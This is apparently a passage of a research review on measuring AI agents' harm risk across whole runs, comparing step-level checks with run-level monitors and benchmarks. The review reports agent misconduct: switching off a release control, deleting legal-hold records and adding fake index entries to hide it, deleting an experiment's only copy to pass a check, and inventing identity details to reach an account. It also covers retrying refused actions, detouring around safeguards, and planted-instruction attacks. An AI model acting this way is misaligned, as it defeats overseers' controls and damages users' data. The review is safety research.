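Even when the per-step averages are correct, an independent estimate can be too low for questions other than whether a run causes at least one harm. In the credentials example, the harm rate among successful runs is 19.2%, higher than the average-hazard estimate of 15.9%.

Repeated harm is also more common than independence suggests. For a run with the credentials, the chance of two or more harmful steps is

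1 − 0.96¹⁰ − 10 × 0.04 × 0.96⁹ = 5.8%.

A run without them has about a 0.02% chance of two or more harmful steps. The average chance over all runs is 2.3%, while the independent estimate is 1.2%. The gap matters when losses add up, for example if each mistake deletes another customer's records. The average number of harmful steps is 0.172 per run whether or not the steps are independent, but assuming independence spreads those steps over too many runs, with too few in each affected run.

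The largest errors come from per-step estimates that are not averages over real histories. In the earlier data leak example, an agent reads, summarises and emails a confidential file. A checker that looks at each action alone might give each a 0.1% chance of harm, and the independent formula would then give a risk of 0.3% for the run. If the agent carries out all three actions in a quarter of its runs and each of those runs leaks data, the true risk is 25%.

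No formula can recover the true risk from those scores. The correct p for the email step is 25%, because that is how often the email causes a leak. The score of 0.1% estimates the risk of an email whose history is unknown. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* similarly criticizes guardrails that check each step separately. *PASTABench* marks, in each of its runs, the first observable sign of risk and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. At the earlier point, the chance of immediate harm can be low even if the risk for the whole run is high.

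Bias in the per-step scores can distort the estimate for a whole run more than dependence between steps does. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues gave models chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied the models' stated confidence in each answer to estimate the chance of getting all four right. Only one of four conditions showed a measurable correlation between errors. In that condition, overconfidence in the individual answers accounted for an error of 0.468 in this estimate, and dependence accounted for 0.048.

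### Hazards that rise during a run

Start-state estimates fail when the agent's own actions raise the hazard. Wang and colleagues collect evidence that one error makes another more likely. When the same models repeated the same tasks, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call was unusual. GPT-4's code edits in SWE-agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference. Better evidence of cause and effect comes from an experiment in which inserting wrong answers into a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

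Wang and colleagues also give a simple model with invented numbers. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. A clean run cannot fail at the next step, so the start-state estimate of failure risk is zero for a run of any length. But if contaminated runs never recover, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

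### SafetyDrift

*SafetyDrift*, by Dhodapkar and Pishori, contains the most detailed estimates of how the risk of a violation changes during a run. They gave 40 office and technical tasks to Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment and ran each task 5 to 10 times, for 357 runs and 2,947 steps in total. After each step, they assigned the run one of five risk levels based on their three features of the state (data read, tools used and reversibility). A run counted as violated once the agent had read sensitive data, used a network tool and taken an irreversible action.

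The full matrix of moves between levels, estimated from 285 of the runs, is as follows:

| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No run in this group went directly from safe to violated, so the estimated one-step risk of a safe agent is zero. The risk over several steps follows from the matrix. Let v_h be the probability of a violation within h steps. For an agent at the safe level,

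v_h(safe) = 0.54 × v_(h−1)(safe) + 0.32 × v_(h−1)(mild) + 0.14 × v_(h−1)(elevated).

Similar equations hold for the other levels. Starting from zero and applying them repeatedly gives these results:

| Steps ahead | From safe | From mild | From elevated or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 32.2% | 19.6% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 39.3% | 25.2% |
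| 5 | 26.7% | 45.4% | 30.4% |

A run that starts at the safe level therefore has a 26.7% chance of a violation within five steps, although its start-state estimate is zero. Among runs that have not yet violated, the hazard rises from zero at the first step to 8.8% at the fifth. After eight steps, close to the average length of a run, the probability of a violation is 44%. (Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3% for mild and 29.5% for critical at five steps. The small differences from the table are consistent with rounding in the published matrix.)

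The matrix also implies that every run would eventually reach a violation if it continued forever, because the violated level is the only one in the model that a run cannot leave. The model has no level for an agent that has finished its task and stopped. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the useful figure is the risk within the expected length of the task.

### Differences between kinds of task

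The 26.7% is an average over tasks with very different risks. Dhodapkar and Pishori used ten tasks of each kind:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |

In research and communication, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85.1% for an agent at the mild level and 96.9% for one at the elevated level. At every level, it was between 56% and 67% in data handling and below 5% in the two technical categories.

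This mixture explains why, in the pooled results, an agent at the mild level seems to be in more danger than one at the critical level. Agents at the mild level were more often working on communication tasks, all of which ended in violations, while the critical level occurred in every category. Within a category, Dhodapkar and Pishori find that higher levels carry higher risks. A monitor that used the pooled matrix would greatly overstate the risk in a debugging task and understate it in a communication task.

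### Is the monitor better than judging each step?

Dhodapkar and Pishori used separate matrices for the four categories to build a monitor. Before each action, it works out the agent's new risk level, looks up the probability of a violation within the next few steps, and intervenes if that probability exceeds a threshold. They compared the monitor with simpler methods on the remaining 72 runs, of which 38 contained a violation. The judges were copies of Claude Haiku that decided whether an action was itself a violation.

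| Method | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Judge that sees one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge that also sees recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The monitor gave 3.7 steps' warning on average and took less than a microsecond per step, while the judges took more than half a second. Giving the judge the three most recent actions did not solve the problem, because it raised false alarms as well as detections.

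The monitor's advantage may come mostly from knowing the task's category. It detected 36 of 38 violating runs and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. If the test set contains a fifth of the runs from each category, as its stratified design implies, it has 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. Flagging all 40 at the start would also detect 36 violating runs and flag 4 safe ones. The published totals are therefore no evidence that tracking the agent's state improved on a rule based on category alone. The judges were at a further disadvantage because they were asked to recognise a violation, not to predict one.

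The monitor also relies on the same three variables that define a violation. Rules based on tool names and file sensitivity labelled 85% of the steps, and a language model labelled the rest. The rules don't take an email's contents into account. If an agent reads customer records and then sends a properly anonymised summary, the run still counts as a violation, and a judge that read the email and correctly approved it would be marked wrong. This probably inflates the violation rate in communication tasks, where sending something outside is often part of the assignment.

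The model's first-order Markov assumption, that the next risk level depends only on the current one, is also inconsistent with the data (p < 0.001). Predictions of the next level from the current level alone were correct 75.3% of the time. Adding one earlier level raised this to 81.6%, and adding two raised it to 83.6%. But a monitor that also used one earlier level had exactly the same detection and false-alarm rates as the original, as one would expect if the category decided most cases.

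Dhodapkar and Pishori split their data by run rather than by task, so the same task could appear in both training and testing. The results are therefore little evidence of how the monitor would perform on new tasks. In 19 further runs with Claude Haiku as the agent, violation rates were similar to Claude Sonnet's, but these runs all used tasks from the original set. The risk levels also don't record whether the agent completed its task, so the matrix gives estimates of P(H) but not of P(S and H).

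## Why can every action be approved and the run still cause harm?

A run can cause harm even when every action is approved, because a step check judges one action at a time, while harm depends on the whole run. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which users authorise a task, permissions apply to single operations, and the consequences appear in the outcome. Its main example is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted 1,206 executive records on the ninth day of a project. A check that stopped destructive commands might have caught the deletion, so the example is an imperfect one.

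Checking each action can fail to prevent harm in four ways. Small risks that the check permits can add up over a run. Actions that are harmless alone can cause harm together. The harm may come from something the agent failed to do, which a check of proposed actions would miss. An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying again or finding another route.

### Small permitted risks add up

Suppose a check allows any step with a hazard below 5%. In the credentials example, loading the credentials does no immediate damage, so the check allows it. Each of the next ten steps has a hazard of 4%, so the check allows those too. Yet a run that has loaded the credentials has a 33.5% chance of causing harm over those ten steps.

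Limiting the risk of each step only weakly limits the risk of the whole run. If every step has a hazard just under 5%, the risk of harm is about 40% after ten steps and 92% after fifty. A stricter limit of 1% would block the steps that use the credentials but not the step that loads them. The agent would hold powerful access that it couldn't use, and the repair would probably fail. Fifty steps just under the stricter limit would still carry a total risk of about 39%.

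The check measures only immediate damage, so it misses most of the risk of loading the credentials. To account for the later risk, a reviewer would have to predict what the agent will do with its new access.

### Harm in a combination of steps

Suppose an agent in two different runs proposes the same call to email draft 14 to a partner company. In one run the draft summarises a press release, and in the other it summarises a confidential file. If a check uses only the call, it must give the same result in both runs. It can approve both and miss the leak, or block both and stop a harmless email.

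A more capable model can't solve this problem, because the call doesn't contain the missing information. If 10 in every 100 such emails leak data, blocking them all prevents 10 leaks but also stops 90 harmless emails. Blocking at random doesn't help either, because a check that blocks 30% of the harmful emails also blocks 30% of the harmless ones on average.

A check that sees the full history can separate the two runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori define "safety drift" as a run in which every action is safe given its immediate context but the run as a whole violates a safety property. How often this happens depends on how much the immediate context includes. When a series of actions adds up to a violation, one action completes it, and a check with the full history and perfect judgement could refuse that action.

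Even the full history of a run may not be enough to reveal a violation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), a paper on the authorisation of agents, proves that some violations exist only in the relationship between two runs. For example, suppose a bank lets its agent offer loans at 5% or 7% but forbids it to set rates by religion. Either offer is allowed, and the violation becomes visible only when two applicants who differ in nothing but religion receive different rates. According to the paper, a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never flags a compliant run detects none of these violations. Nine language models almost always approved the individual actions, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs.

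*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) notes that people with harmful aims can exploit the same weakness by splitting a request into parts that each look plausible.

### LatentRiskBench

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where the same action is harmful in one run and harmless in another. It pairs each of 100 business workflows that end in a policy violation with a harmless workflow that ends in the same action. In one pair, the agent submits a review form to a marketing partner. The harmful version of the form combines details that identify individual customers with their purchase history, while the harmless version contains only group statistics. Other pairs differ in who will receive a message, whether a product update has the required approval, or whether the agent has edited a setting the user didn't ask it to change.

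The language model GPT-4o mini judged the final actions under two conditions. The action-only judge received the company's policies and the action, including its arguments and visible content. The state-aware judge also received the user's request, the earlier steps, and records such as approvals and data labels. It had to work out the relevant state before giving a verdict.

| Type of violation | Cases | Flagged by action-only judge | Flagged by state-aware judge |
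|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the state | 100 | 9 | 96 |
| Visible in the action itself | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The state-aware judge also approved 94% of the harmless twins, so it didn't get its high score by flagging everything. The action-only judge should flag about 9% of the twins, because it sees the same actions in both groups. Its verdicts are therefore almost useless for telling which member of a pair is harmful. Four other models gave similar results, with detection rates of 7% to 13% for action-only judging and 88% to 97% for state-aware judging.

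The action-only score is low partly because Cong and colleagues kept a case only if its final action looked harmless or ambiguous on its own. The 9% therefore doesn't estimate how many violations a step check would catch in ordinary use. The researchers also audited four weeks of records from a marketing agent in commercial use, where the gap between the two kinds of judging was 49 percentage points, smaller than the 87 points in the constructed cases but still large.

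Guardrails that could read earlier steps still failed to stop many state-dependent violations. A rule-based guardrail failed to stop 92% of them, a language-model judge 67%, and GuardAgent, a system that reasons about the run so far, 39%. These results suggest that a check must also identify which facts in the history matter, such as whether an approval is missing.

### Harm by omission

An agent can also cause harm by leaving out a necessary action. For example, it may use a secret key legitimately but fail to delete its copy afterwards. A check for forbidden actions would not catch this, because every action the agent took was permitted.

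*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these missing actions unfulfilled obligations. In one example, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. It stopped once the functional tests passed, without making the server reject expired sessions. Anyone with an old session cookie could keep using the account after the session should have ended.

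Feng and colleagues estimated how common such omissions are by examining coding runs on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether code works and whether it is secure. A language model labelled each unsafe run as involving a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation or both.

| Agent's model | Unsafe runs | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with an unfulfilled obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.77% | 30.00% | 56.92% |
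| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.82% | 33.52% | 45.60% |

The percentages for GLM-5.3 imply that about 51% of its runs were unsafe without containing any forbidden action. Even a perfect detector of forbidden actions would have missed these runs. The figures cover only runs whose code passed the functional tests, because SusVibes cannot assess the safety of the others. They also depend on which actions the labelling model classified as necessary.

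When the agent in the login example wrote code without an expiry check, it could still have added the check later, so writing the code was not itself an unsafe action. The omission became final only when the agent stopped, so in the chain rule for a run's risk, the hazard belongs to that last step.

One remedy is to review the agent's decision to stop. Feng and colleagues tried this on 186 coding tasks. When the agent first tried to finish, a guard model listed the obligations the agent had not met, and the agent could then continue working. The share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, compared with 8.1% after a general reminder to recheck safety. The share with working code barely changed, from 27.4% to 26.9%. Of the 39 solutions that had worked but were insecure, 16 became secure, 20 remained insecure and 3 stopped working. After the review, 22 of the 50 working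 solutions were insecure, down from 39 of 51.

Models often fail to detect unfulfilled obligations. In a separate test on 240 runs, the best of 14 existing models detected 48.97% of them. The guard model from the coding experiment, which Feng and colleagues had trained for this purpose, detected 57.52%. Omissions were also harder to detect in long runs. Five of the existing models detected an average of 42.8% when at most four actions followed the start of the earliest obligation, but only 25.5% when more than sixteen did.

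### What an agent does after a refusal

A refusal prevents one action, but the run usually continues. Suppose a check misses 10% of harmful proposals, independently each time, and an agent makes five such proposals. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. After ten proposals it is 65%. A check that stops most harmful proposals can therefore still leave a high probability of harm over the whole run.

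The 41% chance of harm depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. If the agent repeats an identical call and the check always gives identical calls the same verdict, the chance stays at 10% however many times the agent tries. If the agent varies its proposals, the chance rises with each attempt, and it can exceed 41% if the agent learns from the refusals what the check overlooks.

Agents often retry actions that have been blocked. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail for agents that use tools, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct denied actions. Telling agents why the guardrail had refused a call reduced total blocked calls across five models from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions from which agents recovered, for example by obtaining a missing confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

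An agent may instead find a route that avoids the safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a report before uploading it. If the scanning service is unavailable, the agent might use another scanner or upload the report without an equivalent check. Either route completes the user's task, but only the first keeps the protection. A refusal gives an agent the same reason to look for an alternative as a broken tool does.

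A detailed explanation of what an agent did wrong can make it more likely to choose a safe alternative. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a system that tells the agent which rule it broke, why, and what it may still do. In the paper's experiments, one correction led to a safe action that still served the task in the vast majority of cases. However, the agent executes its revised call immediately, so this method relies heavily on the first correction being right.

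Designers must also decide what happens if an agent keeps proposing forbidden actions. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a forbidden call stays blocked after the last permitted retry, and the system alerts a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a program reviews actions in place of the user. If the program keeps blocking actions, Claude Code eventually prompts the user for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

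Asking a person to approve an action helps only if the person examines the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that reviewing can become habitual. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't show how often users approve a harmful one.

### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax*, by Sah and colleagues, measured how step checks affect whole runs. It covers 2,970 simulated customer-service runs, in which agents handled airline bookings or retail orders. The experiment compared three designs:

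- Tool-Calling: the harness executes each action immediately, without a check.
- Triad: the model plans, proposes an action and then acts as a verifier, which can reject the proposal. The verifier applies general rules but has no explicit copy of the company's policy.
- Triad-Safety: the verifier also receives the policy rules.

The table gives the overall success rate followed by the safe success rate, which counts only successful runs without a violation.

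| Design | GPT-OSS-20B, airline | GPT-OSS-20B, retail | GLM-4-9B, airline | GLM-4-9B, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Calling | 22.7% / 0.0% | 21.2% / 0.0% | 28.7% / 0.7% | 4.9% / 2.6% |
| Triad | 25.3% / 0.7% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 5.5% / 4.4% |
| Triad-Safety | 23.3% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% | 25.3% / 4.7% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

With GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of proposals that broke the rules, yet safe success never exceeded 0.6%. The interception rate is measured per proposal, not per run. If the verifier rejects three forbidden proposals in a run but lets a fourth through, that adds three interceptions to the total, but the run is still unsafe.

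Sah and colleagues attribute the low safe success mainly to agents' inability to find a permitted alternative after a rejection. This explanation seems incomplete, because by their own figures most violations in GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs involved invented data. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. Under its published instructions, the verifier must approve every identity search, because agents need such searches to confirm who a customer is. A verifier that followed those instructions would have approved this search, although the later audit counted invented details as a violation.

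Agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but success was also rare in runs without interruptions. Among runs with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% with only rejections, and 7.7% with both. Rejections alone were therefore associated with only a small drop in success. The near-zero recovery rate for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is based on only three rejections.

In the verifier designs, the harness accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row. This rule could let harmful actions through, but it applied in only 28 runs, one of which succeeded. Treating those runs as failures hardly changed the results.

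The models are a greater limitation. They have about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they failed most of the tasks even without a verifier. More capable agents may recover better. The experiment shows that there can be almost no safe success even when the interception rate is high, but it doesn't show how often this happens with stronger models or better-designed checks.

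### Persistent agents and approving users

An agent that keeps working after meeting an obstacle is more useful on long tasks, but it may also be more willing to break a rule. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested this with three tasks that agents could not complete within the rules. In one, the agent had to shrink a record store, but the store was still too large after the agent deleted everything it was allowed to, because the remaining records were under a legal hold. Another task could be completed only by releasing software without the necessary approval, and the third only by sending protected customer data to a partner. In every task, the agent could stop and report the problem.

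The researchers made the agents more persistent by adding an instruction to finish the task and telling them to continue, up to six times, whenever they tried to stop early. Across four models, this raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3%. Some agents switched off the control that blocked the software release. One deleted records under the legal hold, then added fake index entries so that the records still appeared to be there.

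Lee and colleagues also added simulated users who responded whenever the agent completed part of its plan or tried to stop. A separate control held the agent's first change to a file or database for approval, but it didn't block violations. The table separates the three models with downloadable weights from the commercial model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Condition | Three downloadable models | gpt-5.6-luna |
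|---|---|---|
| No user, no added persistence | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| No user, added persistence | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Assenting user, who says to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Delegating user, who expresses trust | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Questioning user, who asks the agent to justify its last action | 41.7% | 2.1% |

All the conditions with a user also included added persistence. Every user eventually let the agent continue, and none gave it new task information or a safety warning. Even so, violation rates in the downloadable models ranged from 41.7% to 65.3%. An approval's effect therefore seems to depend on how the user gives it, and expressing trust may remove much of the benefit of a pause.

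The evidence that questioning the agent leads to fewer violations than staying silent is weaker. In the downloadable models, there were 60 violations in 144 runs with questioning users and 68 in 144 runs with silent users. The gap between questioning and delegating users was much larger, with 94 violations under delegation. Delegation was less harmful in gpt-5.6-luna, where it produced the same violation rate as simple assent.

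These rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. By design, every way of reaching the goal broke a rule, so a more persistent agent could succeed only by causing a violation. The experiment is most relevant when a user unknowingly asks for something the rules forbid.

### The best case for step checks

A step check can be much more effective if it considers the history of the run. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a small model to judge each proposed action in light of the user's request, the available tools and the run so far. The training examples include pairs of runs that have the same history but differ at the risky step, where one takes a safe action and the other an unsafe one.

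The researchers added StepGuard to an agent and tested it on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test the agent against attacks that hide instructions in material it reads. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful requests and scores how far it carries them out.

| Benchmark | Harm measure without guard | Harm measure with StepGuard | Harmless tasks completed without guard | Harmless tasks completed with StepGuard |
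|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 (score) | 3.4 (score) | 70.9% | 52.8% |

On AgentDojo, StepGuard prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. This is strong evidence that step checks can reduce harm over whole runs, because an attack counts as successful only if it achieves its aim. The trade-off was worse on AgentHarm, where the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks.

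AgentDojo is also a favourable test for this kind of check. Cong and colleagues classified its 27 risky items and found that 25 contained a warning sign, such as a planted instruction, in the output of a single step. Only one required a judge to work out the state from several steps. Zheng and colleagues did not test StepGuard on pairs like those in LatentRiskBench, where the action stays the same and the history changes. They describe it as a safeguard that can make mistakes and has no formal guarantee.

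Small risks still add up when a check has better information about the history. In the credentials example, a check with a 5% limit on each step would approve all ten steps even if it used the exact hazard of each one. Limiting the risk of the whole run requires a rule that also accounts for the risk of the other steps.

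## Do successful runs of AI agents cause more harm than failed ones?

Studies differ on whether successful runs cause more harm than failed ones. In a large test of office agents facing planted instructions, harm was more common in completed runs. It was more common in failed runs in a test of ordinary email, calendar and ticket tasks, and for 11 of the 13 agents in BeSafe-Bench. Much of the difference may come from how each study defines success and harm, and from failed runs that stop before they can do any damage. None of these studies establishes that harmful actions helped the agents succeed.

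### Why the harm rate among successes is not enough

In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) found that 70.65% of completed runs were unsafe. This is weak evidence that success and harm go together, because agents completed 93.7% of all runs, which kept the unsafe share of completed runs close to the 68.0% for all runs. Given those two totals, it had to lie between 65.9% and 72.6%, however success and harm were related.

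To tell whether success and harm are positively dependent, we need the harm rate among failures as well as among successes. The overall harm rate, P(H), is a weighted average of the rate among successes, P(H given S), and the rate among failures, P(H given not S), so the dependence is positive exactly when harm is more common among successes than among failures. An agent that causes harm in every run has a 100% harm rate among successes, but its success and harm are independent.

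### AgentS4D: planted instructions in office tasks

AgentS4D consists of 328 cases built from 76 office tasks. Each case contains an adversarial instruction in one place, such as the user's message, an uploaded file, a webpage or the agent's stored memory. In one case, the agent has to combine four policy files into a staff handbook. The adversarial instruction, in a memo falsely presented as having the HR department's authority, is to include confidential personnel data. Zhou and colleagues ran every case once with each of the 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models, for 6,560 runs.

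A program judged completion and safety separately. It counted a run as unsafe if any warning sign specified in advance for that case appeared, such as the personnel data in the handbook. For some harms, even a blocked attempt counted. No warning sign appeared in 128 runs whose records were too incomplete to show that they were safe, usually because the agent's files could not be exported.

| Verdict | Completed | Not completed |
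|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,344 | 117 |
| Safe | 1,794 | 177 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 117 |
| Total | 6,149 | 411 |

The inconclusive runs hardly affect the rate for completed runs, but they make up more than a quarter of the failures. With them in the total, 28.5% of failed runs were unsafe. Excluding them raises this to 39.8%, compared with 70.8% of completed runs. Even if all 117 inconclusive failures were unsafe, the rate among failures would be 56.9%, still below the rate among completed runs. The dependence between success and harm is therefore positive however the inconclusive runs are counted, but its strength is uncertain.

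### SABench: ordinary requests

SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, points the other way. It tested 11 models once each on 201 tasks, for 2,211 runs. Nobody attacks the agent in these tasks, and harm means an unauthorised write, a change that the user did not authorise. The published counts give this table:

| Tasks | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | P(H given S) | P(H given not S) |
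|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 1,417 | 60 | 154 | 85 | 4.1% | 35.6% |
| Ambiguous | 303 | 192 | 0 | 0 | 38.8% | – |
| All | 1,720 | 252 | 154 | 85 | 12.8% | 35.6% |

Harm was almost three times as common among failed runs as among successful ones. On the unambiguous tasks alone, it was almost nine times as common among failed runs. Including the ambiguous tasks makes the difference smaller because they have no goal condition, so every run counts as a success. For example, if a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email and there are two with the same subject, an agent that guesses and forwards one counts as an unsafe success.

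It seems more natural to count an ambiguous task as a success only if the agent asks a suitable question without changing anything. The agent did this in 281 of the 495 runs. On that definition, 3.4% of successes and 61.1% of failures included an unauthorised write.

One mistake can easily cause both failure and harm in SABench. If an agent replies to an old email that resembles the right one, it fails the task and makes an unauthorised write. Of the 148 unauthorised writes on unambiguous tasks where the user had authorised some change, 103 affected an item that the request did not cover. Unsafe successes tend to involve an extra action. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, and four of the eleven models sent it but also commented on a related internal ticket.

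### The confirmation trial

The same benchmark includes a test of a confirmation policy on three of the models. The policy told the agent to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the workspace or changing an item that the user had not named. The test used all 45 ambiguous tasks and 70 unambiguous ones in which the item was linked to others. The ambiguous tasks always pass, so the drop in success comes entirely from the other 70. The last two columns below give the success rates on those 70 tasks, inferred from the published totals.

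| Model | Unauthorised writes, baseline | Unauthorised writes, with policy | Unambiguous tasks completed, baseline | Unambiguous tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 93% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 90% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 96% | 74% |

The policy reduced both harm and success, although harm in this benchmark is more common among failed runs. Both findings can hold because the table of outcomes compares runs under one policy, while the trial compares two policies. The negative dependence between harm and success within one policy therefore does not imply that a measure against harm will also increase success.

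The drop in success is partly due to the scoring. If an agent asks for permission on an unambiguous task, nobody answers and the run ends as a failure, though a real user could have said yes. A milder policy, which required agents to list their intended changes before making them, lowered the overall goal rate by only 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Its effect on unauthorised writes was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

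### BeSafe-Bench: websites, phones and robots

BeSafe-Bench also has no attacker, but Li and colleagues used a language model to rewrite ordinary tasks so that carrying them out could trigger a particular risk. They tested 13 agents in four settings: using websites, using an Android phone, planning household chores, and directly controlling a robot arm. The first four numeric columns show the share of each agent's runs with each outcome.

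| Setting and agent | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | P(H given S) | P(H given not S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web: GPT-5 | 10% | 15% | 15% | 60% | 61% | 80% |
| Web: AWM | 11% | 14% | 19% | 56% | 56% | 74% |
| Phone: GPT-4-1106-Preview | 19% | 8% | 60% | 13% | 28% | 18% |
| Phone: GPT-5 | 17% | 7% | 51% | 25% | 28% | 33% |
| Phone: AutoGLM | 1% | 1% | 41% | 57% | 50% | 58% |
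| Chores: GPT-5 | 25% | 41% | 6% | 29% | 62% | 84% |
| Chores: Qwen3-VL Instruct | 26% | 32% | 5% | 37% | 55% | 88% |
| Chores: Qwen3-VL Thinking | 18% | 24% | 14% | 45% | 57% | 77% |
| Chores: InternVL3.5 | 6% | 7% | 24% | 62% | 55% | 72% |
| Chores: RoboBrain2.0 | 20% | 35% | 16% | 29% | 64% | 64% |
| Robot arm: OpenVLA | 30% | 20% | 29% | 22% | 40% | 43% |
| Robot arm: OpenVLA-OFT | 35% | 22% | 18% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
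| Robot arm: π0.5 | 14% | 10% | 38% | 38% | 42% | 50% |

(The published outcomes for OpenVLA add up to 130%. The table uses the unsafe-failure share of 21.67% that its overall safety rate implies.)

Li and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5 completed 41% of the household tasks unsafely. That is a serious safety problem, but it doesn't show that success and harm tend to occur together, because GPT-5's failures in the same setting were harmful even more often than its successes. RoboBrain2.0's successes and failures were harmful almost equally often. Only GPT-4-1106-Preview's successes were clearly harmful more often than its failures, and judging by its percentages, it succeeded in only about 32 runs.

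### HarnessAudit: do better agents break more rules?

HarnessAudit (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) seems to support a positive link between success and harm. The benchmark contains 210 tasks with ordinary requests in areas such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each run receives a graded score for completion and another for safety adherence, which falls when the agent uses tools, opens records or passes on information without permission. The averages of these scores can't be turned into the four outcomes, but they can be used to compare agents.

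Agents that completed more of the work tended to break more rules. The published averages for completion and adherence have a correlation of about −0.73 across the ten combinations of model and harness. In the OpenClaw harness, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completion and 0.34 for adherence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77.

This correlation compares different agents, so it could hold even if each agent's own successful runs were its safest. Liu and colleagues also measured adherence within each model, on tasks where the completion score passed a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.8, adherence fell from 0.68 to 0.31 for Kimi K2.6, but only from 0.81 to 0.76 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A run that gets further usually takes more actions, and violations increased with the number of actions. However, tasks that pass a high threshold may also differ from those that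 pass only a low one.

Higher completion did not always come with lower adherence. Moving Claude Opus 4.6 from OpenClaw to Claude Code raised its completion from 0.74 to 0.82 and its adherence from 0.34 to 0.43. Moving ChatGPT-5.4 from OpenClaw to Codex also raised completion, from 0.66 to 0.76, but lowered adherence from 0.53 to 0.34.

### Did the agents need to cause harm?

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs of software engineering, terminal work and biological data analysis. A language-model judge identified 65 unsafe actions, all of them unnecessary for the task, which suggests that agents did not have to cause harm to succeed. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Three quarters of the unsafe actions were irreversible.

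In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the project then passed its check.

The agent could have finished without the deletion, but the deletion did free the space the agent needed. An unnecessary action can therefore still raise the chance of success compared with doing nothing. The audit is good evidence that agents could have avoided these harms without giving up the task, but weaker evidence on whether the harmful actions helped.

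Rahman and colleagues don't divide the 65 actions between solved and failed runs, so the four-outcome table can't be rebuilt. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs included irreversible damage, or 0.3% to 1.2% of the roughly 1,150 solved runs that the published figures imply. The share in AgentS4D was 71%, but every case there contained an attempt to cause harm.

### Planted attacks or ordinary requests?

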